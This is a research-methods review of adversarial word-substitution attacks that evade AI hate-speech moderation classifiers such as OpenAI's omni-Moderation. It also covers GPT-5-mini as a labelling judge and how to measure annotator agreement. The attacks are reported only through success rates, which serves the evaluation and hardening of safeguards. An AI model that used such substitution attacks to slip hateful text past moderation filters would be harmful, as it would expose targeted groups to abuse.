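OpenAI's training method makes their explanation plausible. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company filled sentence templates such as "X is selfish" with either a social group or a random object, such as "black blanket". It labelled the sentences about groups hateful and those about objects safe. A model trained on these examples should lower its hate score when an attack replaces a group's name with something unrelated. But OpenAI also trained an earlier version of the model on such examples, so this training may not explain why the two versions behave differently.

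A classifier that relies too heavily on group names could also stop flagging these texts once the usual name is gone, even if readers can still tell whom the texts attack. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's, and found that they often used identity terms to predict hate. All five missed implicit hate, which often names no group directly. OpenAI's service missed 53% of the hateful texts in one collection of implicit hate. The audit ended in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released omni-Moderation, so it doesn't show whether the newer model has the same problem.

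Perhaps omni-Moderation is harder to fool. The unrestricted attack can try so many words that it might still succeed on nearly every text, while the restricted attack runs out of words to try more often. That would produce the same pattern even if omni-Moderation were wrong about every text it let through.

Part of the apparent improvement might also come from the threshold. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) says that the company recalibrated the scores to more accurately reflect how likely a text is to violate its policies. Becker and colleagues kept the old threshold of 0.37, which may be stricter or more lenient on the new scale.

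The most useful texts to check would be those on which only the unrestricted attack succeeded. The original sample should contain about 19, since the unrestricted attack succeeded on 113 texts and the restricted attack on about 94. If readers found that most of these no longer attacked any protected group, omni-Moderation would have classified those texts correctly.

The new model still misses many hateful texts. The human-checked success rate is 82.5% for the restricted attack, since all ten of its judged texts passed the human check, and 69% for the unrestricted one. With only ten texts judged per attack, the plausible ranges are roughly 60% to 83% and 39% to 88% respectively, so it is unclear which attack exposes more errors.

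### GPT-5-mini as a judge

Becker and colleagues generated 16,524 new texts, too many to label by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, to sort them into hateful texts, non-hateful texts and refusals. They first tested the model on the original HateBench collection, where its labels matched the human ones for 6,772 of 7,838 texts, or 86.4%.

Most of its mistakes were false positives. It labeled 748 of the 4,197 harmless texts hateful (18%) and missed 299 of the 3,641 hateful texts (8%). Its F1 score was 0.865, almost the same as the published 0.864 for TweetHate, the best classifier it was supposed to help evaluate. Its F1 score varied widely between groups, from 0.754 for texts about Asian people to 0.959 for texts about Christians.

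The newer classifier disagreed with the human labels most often on texts from OPT, an older open model, at 28.9%. Some of those texts may be hard for anyone to label, since the human annotators' agreement coefficient was also lowest there, at 0.610. Such difficulty can't explain the classifier's 16.7% disagreement on GPT-4's texts, where the annotators' coefficient was 0.961.

In a second test, on 900 of the new texts, GPT-5-mini's labels matched human labels 87.6% of the time. Of these texts, 200 came from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, which refused most requests. GPT-5-mini matched the human labels on all 200 and on 84% of the other 700.

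These errors affect the third attack sample because it relies on GPT-5-mini's labels. In the second test, about a fifth of the texts that GPT-5-mini labeled hateful were not hateful according to the human labels. Requiring all three classifiers to flag each text probably removed some of these mistakes, but not those that all three made, so some of the attacks counted as successes may only have corrected false alarms.

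Becker and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini only on unaltered texts and judged the altered ones by hand. Its accuracy on altered texts could be quite different, especially when the attack has removed any mention of the target group. Its instructions quote the United Nations' definition, but two of the four examples of hate they include are personal insults that mention no protected group. GPT-5-mini might therefore still call a text hateful after the attack has removed its target. The researchers could have done a first test of this by running GPT-5-mini on the 180 altered texts they had already judged.

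## How to measure and read annotator agreement

An attack success rate checked by human annotators depends on their judgments, so a study that reports one should also report how much the annotators agreed. Most studies use an agreement coefficient such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Both are easy to misread in tests of altered hateful texts because nearly all the texts tend to get the same label.

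### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of texts to which two annotators give the same label. With more annotators, it is the share of pairs who agree, averaged over the texts. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the formula for one text. If c annotators judge it and nₖ of them choose label k, their agreement is

Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (c(c − 1)).

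When three of five annotators call a text hateful and two don't, the proportion of annotator pairs that agree is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4.

People who guess will also agree on some texts. Cohen's kappa, which applies to two annotators, compares the raw agreement Pₒ with the agreement Pₑ that chance alone would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

The calculation of Pₑ assumes that each annotator hands out labels at random, but at their own usual rate. If the first annotator calls a share p₁ of the texts hateful and the second a share p₂, then

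Pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement that would result from pooling everyone's labels and dealing them out at random. For two annotators and two labels, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, simplifies this to

α = 1 − (n − 1)d / (n₁n₀),

where d is the number of disputed texts, n is the total number of labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of each label. In his example, two observers agree on six of ten items, and use one label 14 times and the other 6 times. Alpha is 1 − (19 × 4) / (14 × 6) = 0.095, so their 60% raw agreement is barely better than chance.

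Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It can also count small differences on a rating scale as less serious disagreements than large ones. In another of Krippendorff's examples, the same ratings give an alpha of 0.743 if all differences count equally and 0.849 if the penalty grows with the square of the difference. Researchers who collect toxicity ratings from 1 to 5 therefore need to report which version they used.

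When two annotators label every text, alpha and Cohen's kappa are only roughly equal, because kappa uses each annotator's own label rates and alpha pools them. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, states that the two are equal. In an example from *The Kappa Statistic* (Di Eugenio and Glass, 2004), two annotators agree on 65 of 100 items and all 35 disagreements go in the same direction, which gives a kappa of 0.36 and an alpha of 0.29. (The paper prints 0.418 for kappa, apparently by mistake.) Artstein and Poesio explain that kappa estimates chance agreement between the particular annotators in a study, and alpha between arbitrary ones. Alpha probably suits attack tests slightly better, since the annotators stand in for other readers.

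### The prevalence problem

Suppose two annotators judge 100 altered texts. Both call 85 of them hateful and both call 5 not hateful. They disagree about the other 10, and each calls five of those hateful. Each annotator has then used "hateful" 90 times and "not hateful" 10 times, so

Pₒ = 0.90

Pₑ = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

Now suppose they agree that 45 texts are hateful and 45 are not, and again disagree on 10, with each annotator calling 5 of them hateful. Raw agreement is still 0.90, but Pₑ falls to 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.80. Alpha also rises, from 0.45 to 0.80.

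Di Eugenio and Glass call this the prevalence problem. In their extreme case, two annotators give the same label to 90 items and disagree on the other 10, five in each direction, so kappa is about −0.05. If one annotator gives every text the same label, kappa is exactly 0 whatever the other annotator does, because Pₒ and Pₑ are equal. This happened in some of the checks in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social-media comments about harm from AI. Alpha can fall below zero for similar reasons. *Exposía* (2026), which covers the assessment of student research proposals, reports slightly negative values where nearly every proposal got the default mark and annotators departed from it on different proposals.

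Tests of altered hateful texts are prone to low kappa because researchers start with texts that people have already labelled hateful, and the attack is supposed to keep them hateful. The better it does so, the closer the share of "hateful" labels gets to 100%, and the lower kappa falls for the same raw agreement. An attack that made half its texts no longer hateful would give the annotators a balanced set and could produce a higher kappa.

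The effect may explain why Shen and colleagues' alpha was lower for altered texts (0.788) than for their original collection (0.846). About three quarters of the altered texts passed their check, while just under half of the original collection was hateful. At those proportions, both alphas correspond to raw agreement of about 92%.

A low kappa on skewed data still carries information. One way to see this is to calculate agreement separately for each label, an older proposal that Di Eugenio and Glass describe. In the skewed example, the two annotators gave 180 "hateful" labels between them, and 170 (94%) matched the other annotator's label. They gave 20 "not hateful" labels, and only 10 (50%) matched. So the annotators often disagreed about which texts were no longer hateful, and a label check is meant to find those texts.

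Two other coefficients, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, avoid the low score. PABAK sets chance agreement (Pₑ) at 0.5 and equals 2Pₒ − 1, which is 0.80 in the skewed example. AC1 uses Pₑ = 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of "hateful" labels, and gives 0.88. But Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that both can be positive when annotators label at random. If two people each called 90% of texts hateful without reading them, they would agree on about 82%. Kappa would be 0, PABAK 0.64 and AC1 0.78.

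Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose their main agreement coefficient in advance and to report it with the raw agreement, the share of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. Researchers who choose afterwards could pick whichever coefficient gives the most flattering result.

James also recommends confidence intervals, which matter more on skewed data. With 100 texts, the margin of error is about 0.29 for the kappa of 0.44 and 0.12 for the kappa of 0.80.

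Fixed cutoffs do not work well here. On one widely used scale, from Krippendorff's earlier work, values below 0.67 are discounted, values from 0.67 to 0.8 support tentative conclusions, and higher values support definite ones. By that scale, 90% raw agreement is too low to use in the first example but high enough for a definite conclusion in the second. Di Eugenio and Glass note that Krippendorff considered the scale only a plausible standard.

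### When annotators agree that the label changed

Annotators can agree that an attack has removed the hate, so high agreement does not mean that the label survived. In each row of the table, two annotators judge 100 altered versions of hateful texts and split evenly over ten. The last column gives the range for how many texts kept their label, depending on the final decisions about the disputed ones.

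| Both say hateful | Both say not hateful | Disputed | Raw agreement | Kappa | Labels preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 90% to 100% |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 85% to 95% |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 45% to 55% |
| 5 | 85 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 5% to 15% |

The attack that preserved the most labels has the lowest kappa, and an attack that preserved only about half has the highest. The second and fourth rows have the same kappa because the formula does not depend on which label is more common.

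The disputed texts leave a ten-point range in the human-checked success rate in every row, so a low kappa does not necessarily make that rate less certain. The number of disputed texts is a better guide than kappa to how much the disagreement matters.

Annotators can also agree on the wrong label. James distinguishes reliability, which means applying a scheme consistently, from validity, which means measuring the right thing. If all the annotators treat any insult as hate speech, their labels will be reliable but not valid.

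### Comparing judgments before and after the edit

A majority vote can hide a partial loss of the original label. If all five annotators call the original hateful and only three call the altered version hateful, the majority label is the same, although two annotators no longer see hate. A three-to-two split is the most that five people can disagree over two labels. Under TCAB's median rule, such a text would still count as having kept its label.

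A more informative check records how many annotators call each text hateful before the edit and how many do so after it. In this invented example, five people judge each version of 100 texts:

| Annotators who say "hateful" | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 80 | 30 |
| 4 of 5 | 15 | 35 |
| 3 of 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 of 5 | 0 | 3 |

By majority vote, 90 of the 100 altered texts are still hateful. But the average share of annotators who call a text hateful falls from 95% to 76%, and the number of texts with unanimous labels falls from 80 to 30. Reporting only the 90% would therefore leave out most of the change.

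Alpha would not show it either, since alpha is about 0.05 for both columns even though raw agreement falls from 0.91 to 0.66. Alpha depends on how well annotators tell the texts apart, and there is little to tell apart in the first column because nearly every text there is hateful.

Different people should judge the original and altered versions, so that nobody's memory of the original affects their judgment of the altered text. Researchers should also give the unaltered texts to a second group, to measure how much votes vary by chance. If every reader has an 80% chance of calling a text hateful, five readers will be unanimous about a third of the time and split three to two in favour about a fifth of the time. A drop from five votes to three on one text therefore means little, but a lower average over 100 texts is much harder to attribute to chance.

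Annotators also disagree about many unedited posts. *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (Piot, Otero and colleagues, 2025) analysed two English collections in which three people had labelled each post. About 30% of the posts in each collection had a two-to-one split, so when annotators split on an altered post, the attack did not necessarily cause the disagreement.

### Agreement in two related studies

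Agreement is sometimes much higher than in these collections. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider, 2024) presents GAHD, a collection of about 11,000 German texts meant to trick a hate-speech classifier. In the first round, annotators wrote whatever they thought would fool it, and kappa was 0.83. In the second, they mostly checked translations of texts from Vidgen and colleagues' collection, but they also wrote 138 new texts. Kappa for these new texts was 0.99, which corresponds to a single disagreement.

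One annotator wrote and labelled each new text, and another checked the label. Kappa therefore measures how often the second annotator agreed with the label the writer intended. Writers were also told to produce clear cases and avoid the grey area in the definition, and Goldzycher and colleagues attribute the kappa of 0.99 to how clear the texts were. Word-substitution attacks aren't restricted to clear cases, so the texts they produce may well be borderline.

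*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) studied a kind of word substitution, but without an attack. It used 341 pairs of sentences, where the second sentence replaces a word in the first with a newly coined one, such as "doomscrolling". Three annotators labelled the material hateful or not hateful, with an average kappa of 0.67.

The kappa of 0.67 measures how well the annotators agreed on hatefulness. In the original collection, NeoBench, the replacements were chosen to match the original words in meaning and part of speech, but the annotators did not judge whether the new word kept the meaning. Di Bonaventura and colleagues then counted how often each model's classification changed between the two versions. For six of the 20 models, it changed in more than 10% of pairs. Treating each change as an error assumes that the new word left the correct label unchanged.

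The table compares these results. Raw agreement is calculated from the published counts where possible and otherwise from kappa and the share of hateful texts.

| Task | Hateful texts | Kappa | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAHD, first round | 45% | 0.83 | about 90% |
| GAHD, new texts in the second round | 44% | 0.99 | about 99% |
| GAHD, contrast pairs | 37% | 0.89 | about 95% |
| Newly coined words | about 6% | 0.67 | about 96% |

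The 6% is inferred from the results of OpenAI's moderation service, which gave every sentence the same label and had an average F1 score of 0.484 over the two labels. That score is possible only if about 94% of the sentences were not hateful. With so few hateful sentences, a kappa of 0.67 corresponds to higher raw agreement than GAHD's kappa of 0.83.

Even the raw figures can't be used to rank the methods. GAHD's annotators judged texts that a colleague had written to be clear, while the sentences with new words came from Reddit. The studies also used different languages, definitions and numbers of annotators. To learn whether new words cause more disagreement than ordinary synonyms, researchers would have to put both kinds of word into the same sentences and show them to comparable readers.

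### Error and real difference in judgment

Some disagreement is error that clearer rules can reduce. Goldzycher and colleagues traced many disputes in GAHD's first round to gaps in the guidelines. Annotators did not know whether migrants from countries such as the United States or France counted as a protected group. They also disagreed about texts that quoted hateful remarks without revealing the writer's view, and texts that called for violence against an unidentified group. The researchers clarified the rules, and an expert adjusted the existing labels to match.

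Individual annotators can also apply a clear rule wrongly. In GAHD's third round, annotators checked 3,227 newspaper sentences that the classifier had flagged. They marked 87 as hateful, and an expert rejected 40 of those labels. The rejected labels came from one person, who had mainly marked sentences that expressed hate against unprotected groups or only reported someone else's hate. If the expert had accepted all the other labels, raw agreement would have been almost 99%, even though the expert rejected nearly half of the hateful labels.

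James cites evidence that feedback and well-chosen examples make new annotators more consistent, and that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments. GAHD's results are compatible with this, since kappa was higher after the researchers revised the rules. But they believe annotators also wrote clearer texts in later rounds, so we can't credit the improvement to the rules alone.

Other disagreement reflects real differences between people. James cites a 2024 study that found large differences between countries in how people label English hate speech. The research on diverse perspectives described earlier found that, within one country, people who identify as LGBTQ+ had higher odds of rating a comment toxic. Annotators who disagree for these reasons may have read the text carefully and understood the instructions. Training could make their labels agree only by telling some of them to set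 their own judgment aside.

The same dispute can fit both explanations. Goldzycher and colleagues decided that only migrant groups with a history of marginalisation in German-speaking countries would count as protected. Under that rule, an annotator who labelled hostility towards French migrants as hate speech was making an error. The rule makes the dataset consistent, but a reader who thinks all migrants deserve protection would still reject the "not hate speech" label.

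High agreement may also come from choosing similar annotators. James warns that a uniform group of experts can agree because its members share the same biases. Mixed groups produce noisier labels but can better represent contested matters such as offensiveness.

Having the same annotators label the same items again some weeks later can separate the two kinds of disagreement. If they often contradict their own earlier labels, much of the disagreement is noise. If their labels are stable and differ by background or by how they interpret the definition, more training in concentration or procedure won't reduce the disagreement.

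The choice of annotators depends on what the attack is supposed to demonstrate. A few people trained in a platform's policy are enough to show that a classifier fails to apply it, and a majority vote makes sense there. If the claim is that ordinary readers would still recognise the text as hate speech, the study needs a larger and more varied panel and should report the full count of votes.

### Language models as annotators

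Piot and colleagues object to kappa for hate speech because they think it assumes one correct label and treats every departure from it as an error. The formula only compares labels, and it is researchers who make that assumption when they take a low kappa as proof of bad data. But Piot and colleagues are right that a single coefficient cannot show whether annotators disagreed out of carelessness or because they held considered but different opinions.

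They tested a different measure, normalised cross-kappa, on the two English collections and a Spanish one, comparing three human annotators per post with three language models. The measure compares labels between the two groups and adjusts for disagreement within each. It is meant to estimate how closely the groups' average judgments follow each other from post to post.

| Measure | Spanish collection | HateXplain (English) | Measuring Hate Speech (English) |
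|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the people | 0.784 | 0.510 | 0.501 |
| Alpha among the models | 0.045 | −0.032 | −0.010 |
| Best model against the human majority (kappa) | 0.309 | 0.343 | 0.296 |
| Normalised cross-kappa | 0.357 | 0.412 | 0.411 |

The average kappa between one person and one model was only about 0.10 to 0.12. The normalised measure is higher partly because it adjusts for disagreement among the models. It may fairly estimate a shared tendency, but it is no reason to trust a model's label on a particular post. Piot and colleagues also conclude that the models cannot replace human annotators.

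That conclusion applies to weak models under difficult conditions. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 were all small, compressed open models. They received no definition of hate speech and had to answer with one word, so the DeepSeek model couldn't use the step-by-step reasoning it was trained for. Becker and colleagues' counts for GPT-5-mini on the HateBench collection give a kappa of about 0.73. Those texts were easier for people to agree on, and none had been altered by an attack, so the figure doesn't establish whether a current model can check altered texts.

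Piot and colleagues then asked whether a model that mislabels many posts could still rank classifiers correctly. They simulated classifiers by randomly flipping a growing share of the human majority labels. They scored each simulated classifier once against the human labels and once against a model's labels, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Mistral Nemo's labels gave a tau of about 0.95 or higher on every collection. The DeepSeek model's labels gave a tau of −0.75 on one of the English collections, where they ranked the worse classifiers higher.

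Random flipping makes this an easy test. Suppose a model's label matches the human label with probability q, and a simulated classifier has a share p of its labels flipped. The classifier then matches the model's labels at the rate

(1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = q − p(2q − 1).

This rate falls as p rises whenever q is above one half. With q = 0.6, a classifier with 10% of its labels flipped scores 58%, and one with 30% flipped scores 54%. A poor annotator can therefore rank the classifiers correctly if there are enough texts. Piot and colleagues ranked by F1 instead of match rate, but the results follow a similar pattern. The order reversed only where the DeepSeek model's kappa against the human majority was below zero.

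Real classifiers and attacks make systematic errors. One attack may tend to remove the mention of the protected group, while another softens the insult. A language model that detects the softer insult but not the missing group will overrate the first attack and could rank the two in the wrong order. Testing whether a model can judge these attacks would require human labels for altered texts from each one, including enough texts that are no longer hateful to show whether the model detects the change.
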